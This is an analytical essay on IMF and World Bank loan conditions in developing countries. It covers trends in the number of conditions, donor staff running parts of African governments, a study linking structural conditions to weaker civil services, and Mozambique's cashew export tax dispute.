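Kentikelenis and colleagues studied what the Fund had added to its early package of devaluation, smaller deficits and tighter money. They searched 4,590 documents from 1985 to 2014, including letters of intent, the attached memorandums and the staff's reports to the board. They extracted every condition, 55,465 in 131 countries, and assigned each to a single policy area. Mauritania had programmes in 25 of the 30 years and accumulated 1,058 conditions, about 42 per programme year. China had one loan, in 1986–87, with 28 conditions.

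Programmes in every year included conditions on budgets, taxes, debt, money and banks. The change came in other areas:

- Between 1990 and 2004, more than 80 per cent of programmes had conditions on trade or on the movement of money across borders. The early ones mainly removed tariffs and other import restrictions.
- In the mid- and late 1990s, when the former communist countries were borrowing, 70 to 80 per cent had conditions on state-owned companies, including privatisation.
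- From 1994 to 2007, about half or more had conditions on labour. The share passed 70 per cent in 2004, mainly because of limits on public wages. Later programmes went further into labour law. Greece, for example, had to reduce its minimum wage, make dismissals cheaper and let agreements within one firm override those for a whole industry.
- Conditions on legal systems, competition, business regulation and similar institutions were common from the 1990s, and 63 per cent of programmes had at least one in 2014.

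The United States pushed for this expansion in the mid-1980s because it wanted programmes to change how economies worked as well as balance their accounts. According to Kincaid, the 2007 evaluation found that donors, the World Bank and the European Union used the Fund's structural conditions to monitor their own programmes. Some borrowing governments had asked for particular conditions to help them push reforms through at home. Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset does not show which conditions governments requested and which they resisted.

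Some of the conditions later became less common. By 2014 only about 50 to 60 per cent of programmes had a condition on state companies, and Kentikelenis and colleagues found no condition from the previous decade that required a country to free capital movements. The Fund had changed its position on capital movements. They argue that conditions on state companies became less common because the Fund had largely run out of companies to reform. To test this, they compared 23 countries that had spent at least 19 of the 30 years in programmes with countries that had spent eight years or fewer. The typical long-term borrower had two conditions a year on state companies up to 2008 and none from 2009. The typical newer borrower had one a year from 2009.

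The comparison only partly supports their explanation. If the Fund's demands had not changed at all, we would expect newer borrowers to have about two conditions a year, as long-term borrowers once did. Conditions on legal and business institutions fit the explanation better, since newer borrowers averaged one a year after 2009, the same as long-term borrowers had before.

### Counting the conditions

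The IMF has tried several times to limit its loan conditions. It adopted guidelines in 1968, 1979 and 2002, according to its *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). In a paper from around 2002, the IMF admitted that staff had interpreted some of the guidance, including the limits on structural conditions, so loosely that it had "lost much of its force". The IMF began an initiative to streamline its conditions in 2000, and the 2002 guidelines called for few conditions, all of them critical to the programme.

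Seven years after the initiative began, the Fund's own evaluators found no reduction in structural conditions, which averaged 17 per programme per year in both 1997–2000 and 2001–04. However, in a dataset from Kentikelenis and colleagues, who are critics of the Fund, the average number fell from about 16 a year in 1998–99 to around 12 in the years that followed. The evaluators proposed a cap on the number of conditions per programme. Most of the board rejected it as too rigid and mechanical, and asked the staff to justify each condition more carefully instead.

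Two later counts seem to contradict each other. In 2016 the University of Cambridge reported that Kentikelenis and colleagues had found a 61 per cent rise in structural adjustment conditions between 2008 and 2014. In 2018 Kincaid found that structural conditions had fallen by a third, from an average of 9.3 in 2003–07 to 6.2 in 2010–17.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of years. The 61 per cent rise starts in 2008, when the number of conditions had just dropped sharply, and Kentikelenis and colleagues themselves treat that year as an outlier. Their average for 2014 is 12.1 structural conditions, the same as their average for 2001–07, so the number had only returned to its earlier level. It was still below the peak of the late 1990s.

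The fall in conditions that Kincaid found depends on the unit he used. He counted conditions per completed review, whereas the 2007 evaluation had counted them per programme per year. A programme with 18 conditions a year has nine per review if there are two reviews that year but only six if there are three, although the government has just as much to do. Kincaid reports in a footnote that the number per programme per year did not change between the two periods, because the Fund completed more reviews per programme in the later one. His main count also leaves out reviews that the Fund never completed, so it misses conditions in some of the programmes that went worst.

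The fall per review also came mostly from the end of structural performance criteria, which had averaged 2.5 per review. The number of benchmarks hardly changed, at 5.4. Governments gained something because fewer of their structural promises could automatically stop a payment, but they were not making fewer promises each year.

Critics and evaluators broadly agree once their figures are put on a yearly basis. The number of structural conditions fell around the 2008 financial crisis, then rose again, and in the 2010s it averaged about its pre-crisis level. According to Dawn's *The lender that governs*, the Fund's 2011 review covered the low point, with about 10 structural conditions per programme per year in 2008–10, down from between 17 and 19. Kincaid's count per review was lowest in 2009–11 and in 2016 reached its highest point since the evaluation.

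The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019), which covered programmes from September 2011 to the end of 2017, also found that the number of conditions had increased. Bretton Woods Project's *structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019) describes this as one of the review's central findings. A separate count by Eurodad, a network of European campaign groups on debt, found 26.8 structural conditions per loan in 26 programmes from 2016 and 2017, compared with 19.5 in loans from 2011 to 2013. These figures are not directly comparable with the yearly averages because loans last for several years.

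All these counts give a tax study the same weight as the sale of a railway. They also don't measure how strict a numerical target is. If the Fund lowers a deficit ceiling from 70 to 50, the government loses a good deal of freedom, but the number of conditions stays the same.

### The Fund's position in 2025 and 2026

The IMF's most recent review of its loan conditions covers 132 programmes the board approved between 2018 and 2024. The review's goals included ensuring that programmes help countries restore their external finances and "rebuild policy space" (IMF 2026). A public consultation in spring 2026 drew 83 responses.

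The board concluded the review in September 2026. Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the directors wanted programmes to avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential to restoring stability. The Fund will try out a Medium-Term Structural Reform Strategy, which is meant to rank and sequence structural reforms and keep them tied to the country's shortage of foreign currency. It will also assess programmes more systematically when they end. These plans resemble the promises of 2002, and the earlier guidelines had at best a modest effect on the number of conditions.

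The review points towards tighter budget conditions. Most directors supported having governments make more of their spending cuts and tax rises at the start of a programme, where this is necessary and feasible. Several warned against recommending this generally, especially for low-income countries and countries in conflict. Over 130 organisations had made a similar objection in an open letter, according to Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026). Before the review ended, Oxfam calculated that the budget cuts the Fund requires had quadrupled in size over a decade.

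Having to adjust sooner can reduce a government's choices even if the lender adds no conditions. For example, a government that must improve its budget balance by 60 units over three years could do it by 20 a year, and use the first year to design a new tax or negotiate with the unions. If it has to find 40 in the first year, it will probably rely on measures that work at once, such as raising an existing tax or stopping construction projects. A quick cut may still be better when lenders have already stopped lending and a slower one would only leave the country with more debt.

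The IMF is still interested in how governments meet their targets, too. After the previous review, in 2019, most of its directors favoured more detailed conditions on budgets, such as minimum investment spending or revenue targets. In 2026 the directors also asked staff not to overburden countries with limited administrative capacity, whose officials have to produce the figures, plans and draft laws for each loan review.

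## How outside staff took over the work of government

Lenders had plenty of staff to do the paperwork that overstretched finance ministries struggled with. In the poorest borrowing countries, foreign staff took on more and more of this work during the 1980s and 1990s. They designed projects and worked inside ministries as advisers, and in Uganda a foreigner headed the tax authority. Much of this happened without new loan conditions, so it doesn't show up in a count of conditions.

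Outsiders had done most of the drafting from the start. According to *What came before*, a history of how the Fund and the Bank worked in the 1980s, their staff largely ran adjustment lending day to day. They designed the policies, set the conditions, wrote the reports and judged the results, while borrowing governments had a limited role. One of the Bank's first adjustment loans, to Senegal in 1980, had 32 conditions, and by 1990 the average was 56. Each condition required someone to produce a law, a study or a set of accounts.

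### How the Bank came to design projects

By the 1990s, Williams writes, the Bank in practice chose and prepared projects itself instead of waiting for governments to propose them. It worked from a Country Assistance Strategy, which set out how much help each borrower would get and for what. A government could still turn a project down, but it would have had trouble getting the same money for a project of its own.

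Williams's main example is the Local Government Development Project in Ghana, which the Bank prepared in 1994. Ghana was moving responsibilities such as road maintenance, water supply and some health services to local governments. The Bank's staff had concluded that local governments collected too little revenue to do these jobs, and that property tax was the most neglected source. Local officials had no current register of taxable buildings and no list of the people who owed tax, and few had the training to compile either.

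The Bank designed a remedy for each problem. The project would pay for aerial photographs, which surveyors would use to draw new town maps, and for official street names and addresses, so that every building could go on the tax register. Bank staff specified the maps' scale, accuracy and content, and even which contour lines to use. New computers would print the tax bills. Officials would take courses in bookkeeping, waste management and personnel management, and would learn work procedures, equipment care and safety on the job. The project also included training on the role of local councillors.

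The range of decisions in this one project matters more than the contour lines. Those are probably the least troubling part, since anyone who pays for an aerial survey has to tell the surveyors what to draw. Foreign staff had worked out which tax Ghana's towns should rely on, how to find the taxpayers, how to bill them and what to teach the people who would do the billing. Williams calls this level of detail entirely typical of the Bank's projects. But his evidence comes from the Bank's planning documents, so it shows what the Bank intended, not what the towns did with their maps. Decentralisation was also Ghana's own policy, which the Bank was helping to carry out.

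### Meetings of donors

A poor country in the 1990s might have 25 or 30 official aid agencies at work, and possibly hundreds of charities and other private organisations. This gave governments some room to bargain, because a minister refused by one agency could try another. But dealing with so many organisations also took up a lot of officials' time. In Uganda and Tanzania, a programme with several donors used to need a separate audit report for each one.

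The donors responded by coordinating. By Williams's count from its annual reports, the World Bank chaired 20 meetings of donors to particular countries in 1986, 26 in 1992 and 30 in 1994. If eight donors agree on a position before they see a minister, the minister can no longer play one against another. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mainly rich countries, found in 1988 that the major donors to Bangladesh used these donor groups to influence the direction and timing of the government's economic decisions. Devendra Panday and Maurice Williams, in a 1990 study for a United Nations conference, concluded that donors were doing more to coordinate aid and that the governments of the least developed countries were losing their role in it.

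The number of meetings is a weak measure of control, because it also rises when more countries acquire a donor group. Who runs the meetings matters more. In 1987 Mozambique set up its own commission to coordinate emergency aid, and a former governor of its central bank chaired the meetings. De Renzio and Hanlon (2007), in *Contested Sovereignty in Mozambique*, describe the commission as effective. Donors had to tell the government what they were doing and follow its guidelines, and they often worked in provinces the government had picked. So coordination could also strengthen a government, if the government led it.

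Coordination did not stop donors from competing. In Uganda, the Danish aid agency was giving three districts grants to build up their own administrations, on the principle that local funds should cover at least half the cost of each project. The World Bank then started a nationwide decentralisation programme, financed by a loan, that asked for a local contribution of only 10 per cent. A Danish official called this "bulldozing". The Ugandan government took the Bank's much larger offer. It was free to refuse, but few governments so short of money would have.

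### Mozambique and its donors

Mozambique was an extreme case. The World Bank ranked it as the poorest country in the world in 1990, with output of about $80 per person. *Aid, Debt, and the End of Sovereignty* (Plank 1993) reports that foreign aid equaled two-thirds of its measured output, and that aid per person was almost double the figure for sub-Saharan Africa. It had also been at war for years, and most of the skilled Portuguese had left at independence in 1975.

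The World Bank paid Mozambique nothing between December 1990 and August 1992. In its economic plan, the government blamed the slow growth of 1990 and 1991 largely on late payments by the Bank and other major donors, which reduced how much the country could import.

In 1991 an official of one donor agency told Plank that the agency had to build up Mozambique's administration before it could help, because it gave aid from one government to another and "there is no government here". Mozambique had a president, ministers and a seat at the United Nations, so the official presumably meant that it had too few people who could plan a project, spend the money and account for it. A donor that sees a country this way will naturally bring its own staff.

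Plank described governing under these circumstances as a "complex and perilous balancing act", in which leaders had to keep the aid coming without losing their main supporters at home. This suggests the government still had some decisions to make. Another official told Plank in 1992 that the Bank was a "door-mat" because the conditions on its recent loans to Mozambique were so soft.

Other writers deny that sovereignty had ended. *Donor relations and sovereignty*, a later working paper on Mozambique, accepts that dependence took away some of the government's freedom of action, but argues that before the 2010s donors challenged its capacity "but never its authority". Flentø and Simão, in *The Changing Dependence on Donor Countries*, add that Mozambique could hardly have existed without foreign help, since its armed struggle for independence had relied on that help. De Renzio and Hanlon, whose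 view is closer to Plank's, argue that the ruling party, Frelimo, struggled to keep control of policy after 1985 and had largely lost it by 1995.

These accounts can be reconciled. Authority here means something close to legal sovereignty, which donors did not challenge, and they dealt with Frelimo as the government throughout. But capacity is a large part of policy control, so donors who doubted only Mozambique's capacity could still end up making many of its decisions.

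### Project offices and civil servants' pay

Donors often ran a project through a separate office with its own staff, accounts and pay scale. This let them trace their money more easily and avoid waiting for a slow ministry. But the office needed people who could keep accounts and write reports, and in a poor country many of those people already worked for the government.

Donors can each act sensibly and still weaken a ministry by hiring away its staff. Suppose a health ministry pays its best accountant 100 a month and a new project office offers her 400. She takes the job and puts the project's accounts in order, while the ministry's accounts get worse. The next donor finds that the ministry cannot account for its spending, so it sets up another project office, which hires away more of the ministry's staff.

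The evidence from Mozambique fits this pattern, though it concerns pay in general more than project offices. After 1990 the IMF insisted on caps and cuts in government spending, which limited what the state could pay its staff. According to de Renzio and Hanlon, civil service wages fell by more than half, leaving nurses and teachers below the poverty line. Meanwhile donors offered some people in government top-up salaries and well-paid consultancies.

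De Renzio and Hanlon add that the extra pay went to people who supported the new market policies, while opponents were increasingly marginalised. If they are right, pay affected which opinions survived in the government as well as who stayed. But they give no figures for the extra pay, and Hanlon had advised a campaign to cancel poor countries' debts, so the claim needs more evidence. The scale of foreign involvement is better documented. Between 1995 and 2004, Mozambique received 1.9 billion dollars of technical cooperation, which covers experts and training, but only 1.4 billion of budget support.

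### Harrison's argument that donors became part of the state

Harrison (2001), in *Post-Conditionality Politics and Administrative Reform*, argues that by the late 1990s it was more useful to think of donors in Uganda and Tanzania "as part of the state itself" than as a force pressing on it from outside. The usual picture of a loan negotiation, with the government on one side and the lender on the other, no longer fitted. He reached this conclusion after interviewing officials and donors in both countries in 2000.

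He starts with the finance ministries. Both countries had fought with the Fund in the 1980s. Tanzania resisted devaluation for years, and Uganda, on the Fund's advice, removed a finance minister who opposed the reforms. By the mid-1990s, however, senior finance officials in both countries wanted low inflation and strict budgets themselves. Many had studied the same economics as the lenders' staff, and donors had helped pay for their studies. In Uganda, donors funded a master's degree in economics for twenty finance ministry employees a year.

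Donors also made these ministries more powerful than the rest of the government. Every aid agreement went through the finance ministry, even if the money was for health or local government. An American aid official told Harrison that all the donors panicked when the top civil servant in Uganda's finance ministry left the capital, because their projects depended on him. The ministry had better computers and more foreign experts than other ministries, and it controlled their accounting officers. In 1999 it cut all the ministries' budgets halfway through the year without their agreement. Ugandan officials made these cuts, using systems that donors had paid for.

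Donors also had a working group for each major ministry that received their money, which met every two weeks or every month. The donors chose the chair from among themselves. The World Bank chaired the governance group in Uganda, and the United Nations Development Programme chaired the one in Tanzania. The ministry's top civil servant attended by invitation, and the group discussed how policies were progressing, whether money had been spent and what to fund next. One American adviser in Uganda went to about five of these meetings a month.

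Some foreigners worked in the government full time. The Danish aid agency alone had 22 advisers in the Ugandan state in 1998. Harrison looked for the total number of foreign staff in each government but could not find it, so it is hard to say how much of the daily work they did.

Officials also learned to anticipate what donors would accept. A Tanzanian ministry that wanted money wrote a policy paper with donors' preferences in mind, and it might ask for a foreign expert to help draft it. The political scientist Ole Therkildsen observed that senior officials and ministers often took little part in making the policy. They mainly needed to know whether the paper would attract funds. In a companion article, *The World Bank, Second Generation Reform, and Development in Africa*, Harrison calls this "conditionality at one remove". Donors did not have to make threats, because officials had already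 ruled out proposals that donors would have rejected.

This makes the loss of control much harder to identify. If a Ugandan official sincerely wants low inflation, the government has not obviously lost anything by getting it, and it would be insulting to assume that African economists could only hold such views because foreigners had trained them. A better test is whether officials could have changed course if they had changed their minds. Donors were expected to provide about 90 per cent of the money for Uganda's public service reform, and in the mid-1990s private aid organisations covered 64 per cent of the running costs of its health services. Officials may have sincerely agreed with the donors, but a ministry that chose a different course would have needed to find another way to pay for it.

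Harrison limits this claim to a small group of countries whose economies were growing and whose leaders had accepted the reforms, possibly including Ghana and Mozambique. In Kenya, donors still relied on threats to withhold money. Conditions also remained in Uganda, where the Bank set 86 specific policy reforms for 1991–94.

Working inside the state did not give donors control of it. They had presented Uganda and Tanzania as proof that adjustment worked, so they had reasons not to look too closely at corruption there. One consultant applied for a Ugandan government job and received a fax asking for a bribe. When the consultant took it to the World Bank's office, officials said that it was not their responsibility and that they did not want to know. In Tanzania, a new ethics office was supposed to check about 5,000 declarations of wealth by politicians and senior officials. It had far too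 few staff, and by 1999 it had considered 34 cases and passed none to the president. Donors seem to have had the most influence over budgets and the finance ministry, and much less over how officials behaved elsewhere.

### The lenders' defence

Lenders could answer that they had not taken over working administrations. Mozambique had very few educated people at independence, and Ghana's towns had no usable tax register before the Bank arrived. Without foreign experts, such places would probably have had no project at all. As Williams presents it, the Bank aimed to make up for what governments could not do and to build states that could eventually do it unaided.

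Some evidence suggests that aid did build skills. The Ghana project included a large training programme. In Tanzania, Harrison found that the civil service department had assembled a competent and motivated group of officials, who had drawn up a careful plan for reform. He calls the overall progress limited but significant. Tanzania's government also wanted to replace foreign advisers' medium-term contracts with shorter, more specific ones, which suggests that it expected to need the advisers less.

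Some of the training achieved little, though. Civil servants competed for places at workshops partly for the allowance and the stay in a good hotel, and many workshops had no clear evaluation. An adviser introducing staff appraisals in Tanzania said departments could set themselves convenient targets.

The defence also does not cover everything lenders asked for. Training accountants strengthens a ministry, but the same lenders often asked governments to cut salaries and merge departments. These demands could easily cancel out the benefit of the training, and case studies cannot show which effect was larger across many countries.

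### Structural conditions and the quality of the civil service

Reinsberg, Kentikelenis and colleagues (2019), in *The World System and the Hollowing Out of State Capacity*, tried to measure how the International Monetary Fund's programmes affected state capacity. They expected structural conditions to do more harm than quantitative ones, for several reasons. Skilled officials may leave if the state cuts their pay or makes their jobs less secure. The University of Glasgow's *IMF policy reforms weaken the state, study finds* (2019) reports that wage cuts in Gabon in 2004 made it difficult to keep qualified people. Firms that are about to lose a subsidy or a protective tariff may press officials for exceptions. And a state that sells its companies loses a source of information about industry and a means of influencing it. A government that only has to meet a deficit target can try to avoid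 all of these effects.

The study began with data on 141 developing countries from 1985 to 2014, grouped into three-year periods. Reinsberg and colleagues measured the quality of each country's civil service using expert ratings from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial publication, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. A high score means that officials are skilled, fairly independent of political pressure and able to keep services running when governments change. They compared these scores with the number of binding conditions (those that could hold up a payment) in the previous period.

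A simple comparison would be misleading because the Fund may impose more structural conditions on countries whose administrations are already weak, which is also the lenders' defence. To address this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that affects the number of conditions but should not affect the civil service in any other way. Their instrument was a country's average number of conditions multiplied by the number of countries borrowing from the Fund at the time. The idea is that when many countries need loans, the Fund has less money to spare and asks for more conditions to protect repayment.

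Suppose one country usually gets ten structural conditions and another gets two. The method predicts that the number of conditions will rise more for the first country in a busy period. If the quality of the first country's civil service then falls by more than the second's, the method attributes the difference to the conditions. The researchers also controlled for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all countries equally, and, in most versions, income, democracy and civil war.

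They ran each test in five versions, each with a different set of these other factors. An estimate is significant at the 10 per cent level if chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in ten, and at the 5 per cent level if chance would do so less than one time in twenty.

| Type of condition | Change in the index for each extra condition | Significance across the five versions |
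|---|---|---|
| All structural conditions | −1.0 to −1.2 | 10 per cent level in four, 5 per cent in one |
| Privatisation | −7.5 to −8.6 | 5 per cent level in all five |
| Removal of price controls | −2.3 to −2.7 | 5 per cent level in four |
| Public sector jobs and pay | −1.8 to −4.5 | 5 per cent level in one, 10 per cent in two |
| Quantitative conditions | +0.1 to +0.7 | Not significant |
| All conditions together | −0.4 to −1.0 | Not significant |

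A fall of about one point per structural condition is small, but countries often had several conditions. Three more than usual, roughly the typical variation between cases, would lower the score by about 4 points in the next period. The effect builds up because a civil service recovers slowly. If the number of conditions stayed that high, the loss would eventually reach about 18 points, though most of it would take nearly three decades to occur.

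The result for privatisation looks too large to take literally, because one clause about selling a company is unlikely to lower a civil service's score by 8 points out of 100. The researchers tested privatisation separately from the other structural conditions, so the estimate probably includes the effects of whatever else tended to come with it. For example, countries that had to privatise a lot were often changing their whole economic system.

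The study's estimates for quantitative conditions are too imprecise to show that these conditions are harmless. Even the most precise estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 3 points per target to a rise of nearly 4, a range that includes a fall as large as the one for structural conditions. The study offers moderate evidence that structural conditions did damage and very little evidence either way about numerical targets.

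Countries with IMF programmes did not do significantly worse overall than countries without them, which is some support for the lenders' case. The money and technical advice that come with a programme may have offset the harm from its conditions. The effect of programmes could also be too small or too varied to detect.

Because expert ratings are subjective, Reinsberg and colleagues repeated the test with a survey that asked firms whether officials had demanded bribes. The share of firms reporting bribery rose by 2.7 percentage points with each additional structural condition, or by about 4 points after adjusting for differences between firms, and both results were significant at the 5 per cent level. Quantitative conditions were, if anything, associated with slightly less bribery. This test used only 125 observations from 43 countries, too few for the main instrument, so the researchers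 used a weaker one based on earlier conditions. One of the survey's two sponsors was the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which works mainly in former communist countries, so the result may not apply to Africa.

Reinsberg and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may reflect impressions more than facts, although they match other measures of civil service quality fairly well. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully test whether the instrument works as it should. The Fund is busiest when the world economy is in trouble. If bad times hurt the administrations of countries with many Fund conditions more than those of other countries, for reasons unrelated to the Fund, the method would wrongly attribute the damage to the conditions. They recommend detailed case studies to check how the damage happens.

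To check whether a few very weak states explained the result, they left out fragile states, then the poorest countries, then the tenth of countries with the lowest initial scores. The main findings held each time. So the apparent damage was not confined to places like Mozambique, where lenders could most plausibly say there had been little administration to harm.

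## What elections could still change

In the early 1990s, many African countries that had been under single-party or military rule held competitive elections. The winners took over finance ministries that were already following agreements with lenders and donors. The economist Thandika Mkandawire called these countries "choiceless democracies", in which voters could replace the government but the new government had little say over broad economic policy.

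Mkandawire accepted that many of these elections were real contests. He was puzzled that new democracies followed the lenders' advice more strictly than old ones did, even where the winning movement had grown out of protests against that advice (Mkandawire 2006, *Disempowering New Democracies and the Persistence of Poverty*).

### How creditors come before voters

A newly elected government usually inherits debts. In Malawi, a previously careful regime spent heavily just before the 1994 election, which widened the deficit and pushed down the currency. New ministers need foreign money quickly, so they apply to the IMF and the World Bank and accept something close to a standard programme. By the time parliament debates a budget, the finance minister may already have signed a letter committing the government to a deficit target, tariff levels and a list of companies to sell.

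Parliament can still object, but Mkandawire's *Aid, Accountability, and Democracy in Africa* (2010) reports that many members learned it was easier to let the finance ministry satisfy donors than to argue at length. Elected governments also have more to fear from aid cuts than dictators do, because voters may punish them when clinics close. Some researchers concluded that donors therefore probably have more leverage over democracies.

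Elected officials lose control of other decisions altogether. Many countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, and some set up separate authorities for roads or taxes. The case for independence is respectable, since a government facing an election may be tempted to print money. But Mkandawire complained in *Diagnosing neopatrimonialism* (Africa Is a Country, 2019) that the central banks became independent only of national institutions and still had to satisfy the lenders.

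Under Benjamin Mkapa, who became president in 1995, Tanzania ran a cash budget, spending only the money it had in hand. Its budget rules put debt payments first, then salaries, then everything else. Under these rules, a government that collects 100 in a month and owes 35 to creditors and 45 to its staff has 20 left for medicines, textbooks and repairs. If revenue falls to 90, only 10 is left. Tanzania's budget moved from a deficit of 2.7 per cent of national output in 1994 to a surplus of 1.1 per cent in 1998, while money for maintenance, textbooks and medicines fell sharply.

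Zambia is a more awkward example, because Zambians had voted for at least part of what they got. Frederick Chiluba, a trade union leader, won the presidency in 1991 with the unions' support. His government then abolished food subsidies, cut tariffs and began one of the fastest privatisation programmes in Africa. Urban poverty rose sharply over the next five years. But the manifesto of Chiluba's party had promised privatisation and a smaller role for the state, as Mkandawire concedes in a footnote.

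South Africa depended little on aid, so pressure from lenders doesn't explain its policies either. The African National Congress came to power in 1994 with close ties to unions and communists, but soon chose strict budget policies to reassure investors. It picked Tito Mboweni, a left-wing politician, to run the central bank, and he spent a year understudying the outgoing governor while a publicity campaign tried to convince the markets that he had changed his views. Mkandawire adds other causes, including the collapse of communism, which discredited the alternatives, and the weak organisation of the poor.

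The best support for his argument comes from countries that did not need the money. Botswana was a democracy with a healthy budget surplus, and donors could put no effective pressure on it to privatise. Mauritius kept price controls, generous social security and high protection for its industries. One World Bank index measures how far trade policy favoured the home market over exports, with 1 as neutral. Mauritius scored 1.9 in 1996, while Ghana, Mali and Malawi scored 1.6 in the mid-1990s. That gap is not large, and Botswana also had diamonds. Still, these cases suggest that a shortage of money narrowed the choices more than democracy itself did.

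Parliaments could at least make things harder for donors. In 1997 an American aid official complained that agreements once reached behind closed doors "are now openly debated in parliaments". Mozambique's parliament went further and reversed one of the World Bank's policies.

### Mozambique's cashew nuts

Mozambique banned the export of raw cashew nuts in 1978 so that its own factories would have nuts to shell. The ban kept the factories supplied, but it stopped farmers from selling to foreign buyers, who would have paid more. In effect, the more than a million farming families who earned money from cashews were subsidising the factories.

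The government replaced the ban with an export quota and a tax in 1991–92, and later dropped the quota. The Bank wanted the tax removed too. In its 1995 lending strategy, written about a year after Mozambique's first multi-party election, the Bank offered 665 million dollars if the country freed the cashew trade and met the Bank's other requirements, and 240 million if it did not. These figures come from McMillan, Rodrik and Welch's *When Economic Reform Goes Wrong* (2002). Phyllis Pomerantz, the Bank's former country director, told them that there had been no specific condition, but the finance ministry probably saw little difference with more than 400 million dollars at stake.

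The two sides agreed to cut the tax from 20 per cent in 1995–96 to zero by 2000–01. Meanwhile the government had sold the state's factories, mostly to Mozambican businessmen, who said it had promised them a supply of nuts. The Bank had advised it to free the trade before selling the factories. The factories began to close after 1997. By 2001 none of the highly mechanised ones was running, and about 8,000 people had lost their jobs.

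McMillan and colleagues estimated who gained and who lost. They assumed that farmers would have received about 134 dollars a tonne if the ban had stayed, against the 268 they actually received on average over the following ten years. Farmers sold roughly 35,000 tonnes a year before the change and 44,000 after it. Taking the midpoint, their gain was

134 dollars × 39,500 tonnes = 5.3 million dollars a year

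or 5.30 dollars for the average household, less than four days' pay at the minimum wage. On the other side, 8,091 workers lost jobs that paid about 750 dollars a year, a loss of 6.1 million dollars.

| Group | Gain or loss, millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Farmers | +5.3 |
| Traders and exporters | +8.2 |
| Government (export tax) | +2.0 |
| Factory owners | −8.9 |
| Factory workers | −6.1 |
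| Whole country | about +0.5 |

The calculation in the last line assumes that none of the workers found other jobs. If half had found equally good ones, the country's gain would have been about 3.6 million. The estimate also compares a complete ban with the ten years after it ended, so it covers the whole opening of the trade since 1991, and the tax cuts agreed in 1995 account for only part of the farmers' gain.

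Farmers gained so little partly because they sold through traders. Most had only one local trader to sell to, and they received 40 to 50 per cent of the export price after tax. The exporters sold to India, which bought 84 per cent of the raw cashews traded worldwide. The Bank had hoped that better prices would lead farmers to plant new trees, but they planted only about enough to replace those that died. A cashew tree takes three to five years to bear fruit, and McMillan and colleagues argue that farmers had no reason to trust a price policy that the government had adopted to qualify for loans and might drop.

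A letter in the Washington Post defending the Bank, *Mozambique's Cashew Crop* (2000), argued that the tax had lowered the incomes of about a million poor farmers to protect 10,000 jobs in factories too inefficient to survive. This is a serious argument, because the farmers were poorer than the factory workers and had less political influence. But the Bank's private-sector arm had invested $3 million in one of the mechanised plants in 1996, which weakens the claim about the factories. Rodrik told the Harvard Gazette (2003) that the Bank had exaggerated the reform's benefits and that opponents had exaggerated its costs.

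The dispute was also about who should decide. *Power without responsibility* (Hanlon, 2000) used the case to argue that the Bank's staff sometimes had unchecked power to impose policies on poor countries. When the Bank's president visited in 1997, angry factory owners persuaded him to order a new study, which recommended protecting the factories temporarily. *MOZAMBIQUE*, an article in the campaigning newspaper Green Left, reported that the Bank rejected the study, and that the Bank and the Fund stepped in again when parliament was due to consider a higher tax in July 1999.

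In October 1999, less than two months before a general election, parliament nevertheless raised the tax to between 18 and 22 per cent and gave local factories the first right to buy raw nuts. Members had initially considered banning raw exports. The government set the rate at 18 per cent for the season, whereas its schedule with the Bank would have put it at 5 per cent.

This came too late for the big factories, but the industry later recovered. *Jobs, Votes and Legitimacy* (2013) traces the revival to protection and other help from the state, private firms and some foreign donors. It attributes the government's active support to closely fought elections, a shortage of jobs and the ruling party's declining legitimacy. President Filipe Nyusi eventually declared the export tax a success while opening a new factory, according to Club of Mozambique. Until then, officials had avoided discussing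 protection openly.

Mozambique's voters therefore had some influence over a policy that mattered to them, though that influence took years to have an effect. The cashew tax was also an unusually easy policy to reverse, because parliament only had to change a rate and the change brought in money. Raising civil servants' wages would have cost money the country did not have.

### Does aid weaken the link between taxes and accountability?

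A government that lives on taxes has to get a great many people to pay, and people who pay tend to want something in return. American colonists put this as "no taxation without representation". Several political scientists have argued that aid works in the opposite direction. If donors supply a large part of the budget, a government has less need of its citizens' money and so less reason to listen to them. (The same reasoning would apply to a state that no longer needed its people's labour.)

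The argument began with oil states, whose governments receive oil money directly and can spend it as they like. Mkandawire points out that aid arrives with conditions, foreign advisers and audits, because donors answer to their own taxpayers. An aid-dependent government may therefore be quite accountable, but to foreigners rather than to its own citizens. He also notes that adjustment reduced tax revenue in many countries, because the lenders opposed taxes on trade.

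Bräutigam and Knack (2004) tested the argument statistically in *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, comparing 32 African countries over the 1980s and 1990s. Where aid was larger relative to the economy, expert ratings of corruption, the rule of law and the civil service worsened more, and governments collected less tax as a share of national income. This pattern could also arise if donors send more money to countries that are already in trouble. Bräutigam and Knack tried to correct for this, but any such correction is fragile with only 32 countries.

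In *An Aid-Institutions Paradox?*, Moss, Pettersson and van de Walle (2006) reviewed existing research instead of running a new test of this kind. They concluded that states which raise much of their revenue abroad are under less pressure to keep their citizens' support, and so have less incentive to build effective institutions. They presented this as a serious risk of large and lasting aid, but their review added more to the theory than to the evidence for it.

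Later studies of more countries have mostly not found this damage. *Aid and Tax Revenue* (Clist and Morrissey, 2011) examined 82 developing countries from 1970 to 2005 and found no robust evidence that aid reduced tax collection. The effect may have been positive from the mid-1980s. *Does Foreign Aid Harm Political Institutions?* (Jones and Tarp, 2016) found that aid had a small positive effect on political institutions overall, mostly from steady funding for purposes such as elections, courts and public administration.

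These results count against the claim that aid generally makes governments stop taxing or become less democratic. They are less informative about choiceless democracy. Donors often asked governments to introduce value-added taxes and build stronger tax offices, so tax revenue could rise because a lender wanted it to. The usual measures of democracy cover whether elections are free and whether the opposition can compete, so a country could score well on all of them even if its finance minister had already agreed the budget with the Fund.

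### Protest

People who could not vote against a programme could sometimes make it too dangerous to carry out by protesting. Walton and Seddon (1994) counted 146 protests against austerity in debtor countries between 1976 and 1992 in *Free Markets and Food Riots*. Many began when a government raised the price of a staple food. In January 1984, Tunisia's president, Habib Bourguiba, cancelled a steep increase in the price of bread after days of deadly riots.

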